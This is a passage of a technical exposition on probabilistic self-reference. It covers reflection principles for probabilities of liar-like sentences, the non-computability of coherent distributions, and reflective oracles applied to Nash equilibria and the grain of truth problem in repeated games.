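The amendment makes introspection consistent, but in the finished model the agent is not certain of some facts about its own probability for the liar sentence. The revenge problem involves the same limitation.

### Certainty about certainty

Cieśliński and colleagues describe a minimal theory in which every sentence has one exact probability, including sentences that contain the probability predicate. The theory is consistent, and it keeps ordinary logic and the usual rules for adding probabilities. They require that anything the theory proves has probability 1. They don't require that whatever has probability 1 is true, because it seems reasonable to be certain of simple observations, which could in principle be wrong.

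However, adding the axiom "if P(A) = 1, then P(P(A) = 1) = 1" makes it inconsistent. The proof uses a probabilistic liar δ with the threshold 1.

1. δ ↔ P(δ) < 1, by the diagonal lemma.
2. P(P(δ) = 1 → ¬δ) = 1. Line 1 implies that if P(δ) = 1, then δ is false. The theory proves this, so it has probability 1.
3. If P(P(δ) = 1) = 1, then P(¬δ) = 1. From line 2.
4. If P(δ) = 1, then P(P(δ) = 1) = 1. The new axiom.
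5. If P(δ) = 1, then P(¬δ) = 1. From lines 3 and 4.
6. P(δ) < 1. A sentence and its negation can't both have probability 1.
7. δ. From lines 1 and 6.
8. P(δ) = 1. The theory has proved δ, so δ has probability 1. This contradicts line 6.

This is the probabilistic counterpart of the contradiction in the belief logic KD45. Line 8 is valid only because the new principle is an axiom, so the agent is certain of it and all its consequences. The proof therefore rules out an agent that is certain of all its certainties only if the agent also has this principle among its axioms.

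Similar arguments rule out several related principles. An agent of this kind can't have the axiom that whenever it is less than certain of something, it is certain that it is less than certain. It also can't assert that everything its own theory proves has probability 1, even though each individual theorem does have probability 1. So replacing "true" with "certain" is not enough to escape Löb's theorem. However, one principle of this type is safe to add: if the agent is certain that it is certain of A, then it is certain of A.

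This also has consequences for self-trust. Van Fraassen proposed that your present probability for A, supposing that your later probability for A will be x, should be x. He regarded the same-time version as uncontroversial: your probability for A, given that your probability for A is now x, should be x.

Cieśliński and colleagues show that even this version contradicts their minimal theory. Suppose the agent gives "P(δ) = 1" positive probability. Conditional on that sentence, the principle requires δ to have probability 1, but δ is then false. So the agent must give "P(δ) = 1" probability 0. Since that sentence is equivalent to ¬δ, δ has probability 1. The theory has now proved that P(δ) = 1, so that sentence must also have probability 1, which is a contradiction. The version about later times can face the same problem, because an agent that learns nothing between two moments may keep the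 same probabilities. All these proofs depend on diagonal sentences, so they leave open whether an agent can follow such principles for other sentences, such as those about the weather.

Exact probabilities also conflict with the infinite form of additivity behind the Gaifman condition. Adding this additivity to the minimal theory leaves it consistent, but the theory then proves that some number has a certain property while also proving of each particular number that it doesn't. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction. Campbell-Moore's ranges allow both introspection and infinite additivity in an adapted form, but some sentences then lack exact probabilities. The probabilistic reflection principle keeps exact probabilities and requires introspection only up to an arbitrarily small error.

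## Probabilities in place of truth values

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed the probabilistic reflection principle in a 2013 draft paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They wanted a system that gives every sentence an exact probability and can also describe those probabilities, even for sentences that are themselves about probabilities. Their solution lets the system be wrong about the probabilities it assigns, but only by less than any positive fraction.

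The work began at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was trying to overcome the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky recalls in his announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), that Christiano arrived with the idea and the group spent the week proving that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, the group found a version that looked like it might work.

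An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* explains why the four were dissatisfied with theories like Kripke's. These theories don't limit how many sentences stay undefined, and the undefined sentences include the liar sentence and many about properties that would matter to a self-referential system. An agent can get at least some information from a probability of 0.3 or 0.9.

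### Coherent probabilities

Take a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic or set theory. A probability distribution over sentences gives each sentence φ a number P(φ) between 0 and 1. It is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.

Under the third condition, for instance, the probability of rain is the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind. The draft left out the first condition. Commenters on *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a line-by-line blog post on the paper, concluded that the other conditions don't imply it. Without the first condition, "p and q" could have a different probability from "q and p".

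A coherent distribution amounts to a way of choosing a complete theory at random. The procedure goes through all the sentences in a fixed order and skips any that earlier choices already settle. For each of the others, a weighted coin toss decides whether to add the sentence or its negation, using the sentence's probability given the earlier choices. The resulting theory is consistent, settles every sentence, and contains φ with probability P(φ).

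The 2013 proposal also requires probability 1 for every theorem of T, so only sentences that T neither proves nor refutes can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. This is demanding because, as *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out, Peano arithmetic can prove what any halting program outputs. A coherent distribution therefore has to be certain of every such output, including the trillionth digit of π, however long the program takes to run.

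### The outer reflection principle

Adding a symbol P to the language lets its sentences mention probabilities. P(φ) is the number that the distribution gives φ, while P(⌜φ⌝), with corners, is an expression inside the language. Coherence alone doesn't make the two agree. A coherent distribution could give probability 1 both to φ and to the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) ≠ 1.

The obvious way to connect them is to require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

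a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent distribution satisfies the two-way requirement. The probabilistic liar δ is provably equivalent to P(⌜δ⌝) < 1. Under the requirement, P(δ) is below 1 exactly when the system assigns probability 1 to the statement P(⌜δ⌝) < 1. Because that statement is equivalent to δ, a coherent distribution must give both the same probability. P(δ) would then be below 1 exactly when it equals 1, which is a contradiction.

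Christiano and his co-authors kept one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Under the outer reflection principle, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. This implies a partial converse. If the system gives any positive probability to a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) were above b, for example, the system would be certain of that and would give the interval zero probability.

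### A sentence about its own probability

Let W be a sentence provably equivalent to P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3, or in English, "my probability is below 0.3".

Suppose that P(W) is 0.4. This lies between 0.35 and 0.45, so the system is certain that W's probability is above 0.35 and therefore that W is false. That means P(W) is 0, not 0.4. Suppose instead that P(W) is 0.2. Then the system is certain that W's probability is below 0.25 and therefore that W is true, so P(W) is 1, not 0.2. The same reasoning excludes every value other than 0.3.

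If P(W) is exactly 0.3, the system is certain that W's probability is between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on for ever narrower intervals. Each interval contains numbers on both sides of 0.3, so none of them determines whether W is true. Since W is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 0.3, the system assigns probability 0.3 to this probability being slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to it not being below 0.3.

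Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2. The principle also applies here, and it implies that her degree of belief must be 1/2. She can be certain that it is within a millionth of 1/2, but she can't tell whether it is slightly below. A degree of belief of 1/2 gives her a fair price for a bet, which a range from 0 to 1 does not.

### Why such a distribution exists

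The argument about W shows what W's probability would have to be, but not that one distribution can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, including sentences about each other's probabilities. The existence proof requires finding a distribution that assigns probability 1 to a correct description of itself.

1. Let 𝒜 be the set of coherent distributions over the extended language that give every theorem of T probability 1. One can picture each distribution as a point in a space with one coordinate, from 0 to 1, for every sentence. The set is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two of its members is also a member. It is also compact, which guarantees that any sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member. It isn't empty, because T has a model, and one member of 𝒜 gives probability 1 to whatever is true in that model.
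2. For each distribution P in 𝒜, write down its reflection axioms. These are all the sentences "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" for which P(φ) does lie strictly between a and b. Together they describe P to any desired precision.
3. Let f(P) be the set of distributions in 𝒜 that are certain of all of P's reflection axioms. There is always at least one. T's own axioms don't mention the new symbol, so one can take a model of T, interpret the symbol as P, and give probability 1 to everything true in the result. The set f(P) is also convex, because averaging two distributions that are both certain of an axiom gives a third that is certain of it.
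4. Check that f has a closed graph. This means that if some distributions P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and members Q₁, Q₂, … of their respective sets f(P₁), f(P₂), … converge to Q, then Q belongs to f(P). Suppose that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. From some point on, Pₙ(φ) does too, so Qₙ is certain of "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b". The limit Q must then be certain of it as well.
5. Apply the Kakutani fixed-point theorem. It states that a map with these properties, from points of a compact convex set to non-empty convex subsets of it, has a point that belongs to its own image. So some P is a member of f(P). This P is certain of its own reflection axioms, which is the outer reflection principle.

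Kakutani's original theorem covers only spaces with finitely many dimensions, and commenters on the announcement supplied the infinite-dimensional version that the proof needs.

W shows what the theorem contributes. If a distribution gives W a probability x below 0.3, any distribution in its image gives W probability 1. If x is above 0.3, any distribution in its image gives W probability 0. If x is exactly 0.3, the reflection axioms don't determine which side of 0.3 the number is on, so a distribution in the image can give W any probability from 0 to 1. Plotted against x, these probabilities form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at x = 0.3, and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, crosses the vertical part at height 0.3. If the axioms stated exact values, the vertical part would shrink to a single point at height 0, and the graph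 would miss the diagonal.

The strict inequalities also matter in step 4. A sequence of probabilities can converge to 0.3 without any of them equaling 0.3, so certainty about exact values may not hold in the limit. One of the paper's authors wrote in the discussion that the group had tried intervals that include their endpoints "a fair bit", without success.

### What the small error costs

In the excerpt that MIRI published, the authors argue that allowing intermediate probabilities loses very little, because people already have to treat most meaningful assertions as probable rather than certain. In the discussion under the announcement, one of them compared the loss of exactness to programming with decimal numbers. The system can state that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70%, but not that it is exactly 70%, and careful programmers already avoid relying on exact comparisons between such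 numbers. The paper concludes that, in a way, truth is undefinable only because complete certainty requires "infinite precision".

This seems right for most purposes, since an engineer who knows a failure probability to within a billionth rarely needs more. But the error has odd consequences for what the system believes about itself. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considered a sentence Z that is provably equivalent to P(⌜Z⌝) = 0. If Z had a positive probability, the system would be certain of this, and so certain that Z was false. Z's probability must therefore be 0. But then the system is certain that Z is false, and so certain that Z's probability is not 0. For every positive integer n, it is also certain that this probability is below 1/n.

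So if the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that probabilities are never negative, it also assigns probability 1 to P(⌜Z⌝) being an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The theories that the distribution does not rule out can therefore hold only in nonstandard models, which contain infinitely large "whole numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, whose reciprocals are infinitesimals. The system's symbol for its own probabilities need not stand for its actual probabilities, though the two differ by at most an infinitesimal.

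The distribution also violates the Gaifman condition. Ordinary mathematics proves that every positive number is larger than 1/n for some whole number n, so the distribution assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜Z⌝) is larger than 1/n for some n. Yet for each particular n, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜Z⌝) is smaller than 1/n.

### Whether it escapes Tarski's theorem

Some early readers doubted that the result was as large an advance on Tarski as its authors believed. One suspected that it inadvertently brought back a separate, higher language, because the paper doesn't show that any formula of the original language defines P. The same reader observed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial because it required reflection only for sentences that don't mention P, and a distribution that assigns only probabilities 0 and 1 could satisfy that.

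The second complaint turned out to concern a misprint. The proof covers the extended language, where the sentence "my probability is below 0.5" rules out a distribution that uses only 0 and 1. The first complaint has more substance, because P is a new symbol and not a formula of the old language, and the principle that ties it to the actual numbers is stated from outside the system. Still, Tarski's theorem also rules out adding a new truth symbol that obeys schema T for all sentences. The 2013 result shows that a new probability symbol can obey an approximate version of the schema for all sentences, which improves on a hierarchy.

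It is less clear that the paper defines truth, as its title suggests it does. A consistent theory of this kind can't refute the claim that its own axioms are inconsistent, so a coherent distribution may give that false claim a positive probability. One of the authors confirmed in the discussion that the paper's distribution does. The distribution can describe its own probabilities very accurately even when those probabilities are wrong.

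### Why the system can't assert the principle

A reflective agent would ideally know that its beliefs about its own probabilities are reliable. It would then accept the inner reflection principle, which is a single sentence in the system's own language:

For all sentences φ and rational numbers a and b, if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then P(⌜a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b⌝) = 1.

Löb's theorem gives reason to expect trouble with the inner principle, since a theory can't prove its own soundness even if it is sound. No coherent distribution that satisfies the outer principle can give positive probability to the inner principle together with its own coherence. An agent with such a distribution therefore can't update on the two together, as it would on evidence, and reason from there, since that would require giving them at least a small positive probability.

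Let R be the sentence "P is coherent, and the inner principle holds", where coherence includes certainty about T's theorems. The proof again uses δ.

1. δ ↔ P(⌜δ⌝) < 1, by the diagonal lemma.
2. R implies that P(⌜δ⌝) = 1. Assume R, and suppose that P(⌜δ⌝) were below 1. By the inner principle, the system would be certain of that. By line 1 and coherence it would then be certain of δ, so P(⌜δ⌝) would be 1 after all.
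3. R implies ¬δ. From lines 1 and 2.
4. P(¬δ) ≥ P(R). Line 3 is a theorem, so the distribution gives it probability 1.
5. Suppose that P(R) > 0. Then P(δ) < 1, from line 4.
6. P(P(⌜δ⌝) < 1) = 1. The outer principle, applied to line 5.
7. P(δ) = 1. From lines 1 and 6. This contradicts line 5, so P(R) = 0.

Lines 5 to 7 also show that the outer principle alone forces P(δ) to be 1. The system is then certain of δ, and therefore certain that δ's probability is less than 1. The gap can only be infinitesimal, and it keeps the system consistent. But R implies that the probability is exactly 1, so the system has to reject R. Cieśliński and colleagues used the same liar sentence to show that a system can't have "if I am certain, I am certain that I am certain" as an axiom. The result about R is stronger in one respect, because it rules out giving R any positive probability, not just certainty.

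Coherence doesn't cause the problem, since a distribution can satisfy the outer principle and be certain of its own coherence. This holds at least for theories that are true of the ordinary whole numbers, because one can add a statement of coherence to the axioms in the existence proof. Such a distribution is certain that the inner principle is false.

The system can be certain of approximate versions, at least one sentence at a time. For any sentence φ, interval from a to b, and small margin ε, the system is certain that if φ's probability lies between a and b, then the system is more than 1 − ε confident that this probability lies between a − ε and b + ε. If the system gave positive probability to an exception, it would also give positive probability to P(⌜φ⌝) being between a and b. By the partial converse, P(φ) would then actually lie between a and b or equal one of them. The outer principle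 would make the system certain that the probability lies in the wider interval. By the same principle, the system would be certain that its confidence in this is above 1 − ε, so the probability of an exception would be zero, contradicting the assumption.

An agent would want one sentence that covers every φ and every interval, so that it can rely on beliefs it hasn't examined. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* reports that nobody knew whether some weaker principle could be useful, true of the system, and also asserted by the system. The outer principle alone proved too weak for several of its intended uses. It allows an agent to keep trusting its later self to press a button, even though the later self never does, and it barely constrains beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take.

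### What a program could compute

The existence proof is non-constructive. It shows that a reflective distribution exists but gives no method for finding one. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the announcement and wrote that solving the Löbian obstacle would still require a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

Dropping the requirement of certainty does not make the probabilities computable. Suppose that a program always halts with a fraction, and gives more than 1/2 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and less than 1/2 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence equivalent to "the program gives this sentence 1/2 or less". Peano arithmetic can verify the program's output. If the output is 1/2 or less, the sentence is a theorem, so the output should have been more than 1/2. If the output is more than 1/2,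 Peano arithmetic refutes the sentence, so the output should have been less than 1/2. Predict runs into the same problem when it faces a contrary program.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) works out how far from computable such probabilities have to be. It takes up the philosopher Hilary Putnam's requirements that a logic of scientific reasoning have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities accessible enough for a learning machine to use. These two requirements conflict when the language includes arithmetic.

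Their first result is that any coherent distribution that assigns probability 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof is by induction on the hierarchy of Σ and Π sentences. If a Σ₁ sentence "some number has property A" is true, Peano arithmetic proves it, so its probability is 1. If it is false, Peano arithmetic refutes "one of the numbers from 0 to n has property A" for each n, so each of these sentences has probability 0. By the Gaifman condition, the probability of the Σ₁ sentence is the limit of these probabilities, so it is also 0. Π₁ sentences are negations of Σ₁ sentences, so the true ones have probability 1 and the false ones 0. The same argument then applies to Σ₂ sentences, and so on up the hierarchy.

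Such a distribution is in effect a truth predicate, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines it. Mercier and colleagues also show that leaving the Gaifman condition out of the axioms is not enough to avoid the problem, because the condition follows from the assumption that the ordinary whole numbers are the only ones.

They then drop that assumption and keep two requirements based on provability. Every theorem has probability 1, and if the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities. Some such distributions are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but there is no way to know how close the current guess is. One construction goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless the theory, together with the sentences already accepted,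 refutes it. A program can start by accepting every sentence and revise its choices when it finds a refutation. The construction yields only the probabilities 0 and 1. To get values in between, one can run it from several sets of extra assumptions about the world and average the results.

No distribution of this kind is computable. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities to any desired precision. It could then go through the sentences in order and, for each one, choose either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first finds to have positive probability together with the earlier choices. At least one of the two does, because the probabilities come from a random choice of a complete theory, and a sufficiently precise calculation will confirm it. The program would therefore compute a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem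 rules out. The same argument excludes programs that can only approach the probabilities steadily from below, or only from above.

The two provability requirements are essentially the same ones that Christiano and his co-authors imposed before they added any reflection principle. Their distributions over theories that include arithmetic therefore can't be computable either, and self-reference is not the cause. The 2013 proposal doesn't require the Gaifman condition, and the sentence Z shows that it can't satisfy the condition for sentences about its own probabilities. The first result, in which probabilities reduce to truth values, therefore doesn't apply to it.

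The positive result doesn't carry over so easily. A distribution that obeys the outer principle must assign probability p to the sentence "my probability is below p" for every fraction p between 0 and 1. It therefore has infinitely many values, so it can't be an average of finitely many complete theories, which has only finitely many. The construction by Mercier and colleagues thus leaves open whether a reflective distribution could be limit-computable.

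They consider limit-computability too weak for practical use in any case. Statisticians also rely on methods that are guaranteed to work only in the long run, but they usually know something about how fast the errors shrink. Here, a program may have answered 0.9 for a year and still be about to change its answer to 0.1. The authors suggest no longer requiring the agent to be certain of every theorem, only that it can conclude B once it has learned A and that A implies B. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed working with approximations to coherent distributions, so that an agent could remain uncertain about a calculation it hadn't finished.

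## Oracles that randomise where a definite answer would contradict itself

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's question in a single step. In general, a halting oracle can't predict programs that consult it. In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues described a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

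### Queries and cutoffs

The programs can toss coins and query the oracle, so each has some probability of outputting 1 and some of outputting 0. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a threshold p, a fraction between 0 and 1. It represents the question "Is the probability that T outputs 1 on input x greater than p?" T can also query the oracle, including about itself.

An oracle is reflective if every program and input has a cutoff q such that:

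- the oracle answers yes if the threshold is below q;
- it answers no if the threshold is above q;
- it may answer at random if the threshold equals q.

If T always halts with a 0 or a 1, then q is the probability that T outputs 1. Repeating a query at the cutoff is like tossing the same weighted coin again, so the answers can differ even though the chance of a yes stays the same.

Let C be a program that queries the oracle on whether C outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. C is the earlier counterexample to Predict, with the oracle in Predict's place. A definite answer would be wrong either way, and the oracle may randomise only if C's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2. Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin toss. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, C outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle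 answers yes with probability 0.7. The sentence W, "my probability is below 0.3", had probability 0.3 for the same reason.

If C makes the original query 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, the oracle can still stay consistent by answering each query with a fair coin toss.

### Finding a probability without running the program

A program can find a cutoff to any precision by binary search. Suppose the cutoff is 0.3. The oracle answers no to the threshold 1/2, yes to 1/4 and no to 3/8, so the cutoff is between 1/4 and 3/8. Each further query halves the interval, and after 20 queries it is less than a millionth wide.

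The search passes T's code to the oracle instead of running T, so it avoids the endless loop in which Q calls Predict and Predict calls Q. Two agents can look up each other's probabilities this way, and both searches finish.

Sometimes the search tries a threshold that is exactly the cutoff. If the cutoff is 1/2, for example, the first answer may be random. After a yes, all later answers are no and the search closes in on 1/2 from above; after a no, it closes in from below. The result is correct either way, but the program cannot determine whether the cutoff is exactly 1/2 or a tiny amount away from it.

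No reflective oracle could let programs test for exact equality. Otherwise, a program could test whether its own probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, always output 1 if so, and toss a fair coin if not. Either result of the test would be wrong.

### Programs that never halt

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. Its cutoff can then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. If the cutoff is 0.4, other programs can treat 0.4 as the probability of a 1 and 0.6 as the probability of a 0. In effect, the oracle divides the 0.3 probability of running forever between the two outputs. If a program never halts, its cutoff can be any number from 0 to 1.

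A reflective oracle is useful for an agent that learns by comparing hypotheses. The agent needs a list of hypotheses that each give complete probabilities, but no program can list exactly the programs that always halt. The agent can instead list all programs and use the oracle to fill in any missing probabilities.

The probabilities the oracle fills in needn't be sensible. For example, a program might search for the day on which an agent presses a button. If the agent never presses it, the search runs forever, but the oracle may still predict that the search succeeds.

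### A ladder of oracles

The usual way to get a stronger oracle is stratification. A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, the next oracle answers questions about programs that use the halting oracle, and so on. No oracle in this hierarchy can answer all questions about programs that use that same oracle.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes what this means for prediction. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of learning from data, averages the predictions of all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. The average predicts almost as well as the best program in it, but no ordinary program can compute its forecasts. A halting oracle makes them computable, but programs that use the oracle then become hypotheses too, and averaging over this larger class requires the next oracle up. So at every level of the ladder, the ideal predictor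 is more powerful than anything it can predict.

A reflective oracle removes this gap. One of the programs that use it predicts almost as well as any of the others, so the ideal predictor can be one of its own hypotheses.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as the proof for the 2013 reflection principle did. Start with a guess that gives every query a probability of a yes and every program a probability of outputting 1. The following rules turn one guess into another:

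- A program that has halted gets probability 1 if its output is 1, and probability 0 if its output is 0.
- A program about to take an ordinary step gets the probability that the old guess gave to the program's next state. If it is about to toss a coin or query the oracle, it gets the average over the possible next states, weighted by their chances.
- A query gets a certain yes if the old guess put the program's probability above the threshold, and a certain no if below. If the two are equal, the query can get any probability.

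A fixed point is a guess that the rules can return unchanged, and its query probabilities define a reflective oracle. If the last rule had to give a definite yes or no when the probability equals the threshold, the program C would have no fixed point.

### Approaching an oracle in the limit

Kakutani's theorem doesn't give a way to find the oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a program can at least approach one. The program lists all queries in a fixed order and then searches as follows.

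1. At stage k, it chooses a table that gives a probability of a yes for each of the first k queries, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It tests the table by running the programs in those queries for k steps each, with the table in place of the oracle. A run stops without output if it needs an answer that the table lacks.
3. It rejects the table if these short runs already show that some answer is wrong. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability above the threshold, the table must have a certain yes for that query.
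4. If the table passes, the program extends it by one query and refines the earlier answers slightly. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different table.

The search never runs out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers produces tables that pass every test. There are finitely many tables at each stage, so the program returns to any given stage only finitely often. The program's answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle, so some reflective oracles are limit-computable. The construction by Mercier and colleagues left open whether any distributions that obey the outer reflection principle are limit-computable.

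As with anything limit-computable, we can't tell how close the current answers are to their limits. The search is also impractically slow. At stage 10, each of the ten queries has 1,025 possible answers, so there are more than 10³⁰ possible tables.

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a version of C could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes about it, instead of querying the oracle. It would output 0 if that probability was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This program is deterministic, so the oracle has to give a definite answer about it, but the program's output always contradicts that answer. The original C avoids the contradiction because it receives only one random answer, not the probability of a yes.

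Leike and colleagues used a similar argument to prove that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Such a program would have to work with a limit-computable oracle. A program could then use the solution to the halting problem to calculate that oracle's answers, which leads to the same contradiction.

### Matching pennies

An agent can use a reflective oracle to make decisions. Suppose it has two actions, 1 and 0, and that u(1) and u(0) are the expected payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent uses a program E that works out the consequences of both actions and outputs 1 with probability

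(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about E with the threshold 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, but either choice is fine. Because the agent makes only one query, it always halts, so other agents can include it in their models of the world without starting an endless loop.

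The table gives the payoffs in Matching Pennies, where the first player wants the choices to match. The first player's payoff comes first.

| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let action 1 be heads, and suppose the first player plays heads with probability a and the second with probability b. The first player expects a payoff of b from heads and 1 − b from tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability b. The second player expects 1 − a from heads and a from tails, so its version of E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The first player therefore plays heads for certain if b is above 1/2, and the second does if a is below 1/2.

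If a were above 1/2, the second player would always play tails. The first player would then always play tails too, so a would be 0. If a were below 1/2, the second player would always play heads, so the first would as well, and a would be 1. So a must be 1/2, and b must also be 1/2, because otherwise the first player would have a definite best choice.

These strategies are a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium if they share a reflective oracle. Classical game theory assumes that players can randomise, but in this model the randomness comes from the oracle, and each agent treats the others as an ordinary part of its environment.

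They also proved the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and can pass only if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. In one equilibrium both keep left, in another both keep right, and in a third each tosses a fair coin. The oracle, rather than the drivers' reasoning, determines which equilibrium they play.

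Fallenstein and colleagues also use games to construct small parts of an oracle. They consider a set of n queries about programs that each make at most B queries, all from that same set, and describe a game with n(2B + 1) players in which any Nash equilibrium provides consistent answers. For the program C, both n and B are 1, so three players are enough.

### The grain of truth problem

In these games, each agent knows how the others choose, but usually an agent has to learn this by watching. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the opponent might have, and updates it after every round. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that when such players repeat a game forever, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each one's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain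 of truth.

The condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also a Bayesian player. The class of strategies must contain a player's best response even when that player is unsure which strategy in the class its opponent is using.

One small class of this kind exists for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One member has no set round and defects only after the other player does. Once someone has defected, the opponent will never cooperate again, so the best response is to defect from then on. Before that, a player only has to decide how long to cooperate. The best response is therefore always in the class.

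This fails if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, because the best response may then be outside the class. Including every possible strategy also fails, because there are too many for a useful prior.

Leike and colleagues proposed using the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with one fixed reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) corrected and completed the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

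- With suitable weights, the average of all strategies in the class is also in the class. A player can therefore use it as a prior that gives every strategy some probability.
- The best response to this prior is in the class too. A program can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but if two actions are exactly equally good, it could go on comparing them forever. One query to the oracle settles the matter, perhaps at random.

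Wyeth and colleagues then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In repeated Matching Pennies, for instance, Bayesian players who care almost only about the current round eventually play heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. However, that response may be too complex for the class.

The theorem requires players to know the rules of the game. If they don't, even a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe a repeated game of Matching Pennies in which the first player keeps playing heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. Each is almost certain that departing from its routine would give it a payoff of 0 forever. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, so neither risks a change, although the second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads.

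Thompson sampling avoids this trap. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With these random choices, players explore enough that, with probability approaching 1, each player's strategy comes within any chosen margin of a best response.

Reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that players who use Thompson sampling may never learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium.

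### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar had published results in 1997 and 2005 that seemed to rule out a solution. For games like Matching Pennies, no class of strategies can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: the class remains the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: for any strategy in the class that randomises, the class also has a deterministic strategy that always picks actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed positive probability.
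- Consistency: each player has a nearly best response in the class.

The class based on a reflective oracle violates purity. Given a numbered list of all programs, a contrary strategy can query the oracle in round t about program t. It plays tails if that program is more likely to play heads, and heads if it is more likely to play tails. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some program on the list, say number 50. In round 50, the contrary strategy has probability 0 of making the same choice as that program. So no deterministic strategy in the class always stays within the choices that the contrary strategy might make.

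Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. If we change the payoffs by small random amounts, two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, so in Matching Pennies they either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow payoffs to be changed by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can create exact ties. It can do so because players' beliefs include programs that sometimes never halt, and the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the solution look less like ordinary learning, because the players randomise as a result of the oracle adjusting their beliefs about these programs by the amount needed to produce a tie.

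### Learning part of a pattern

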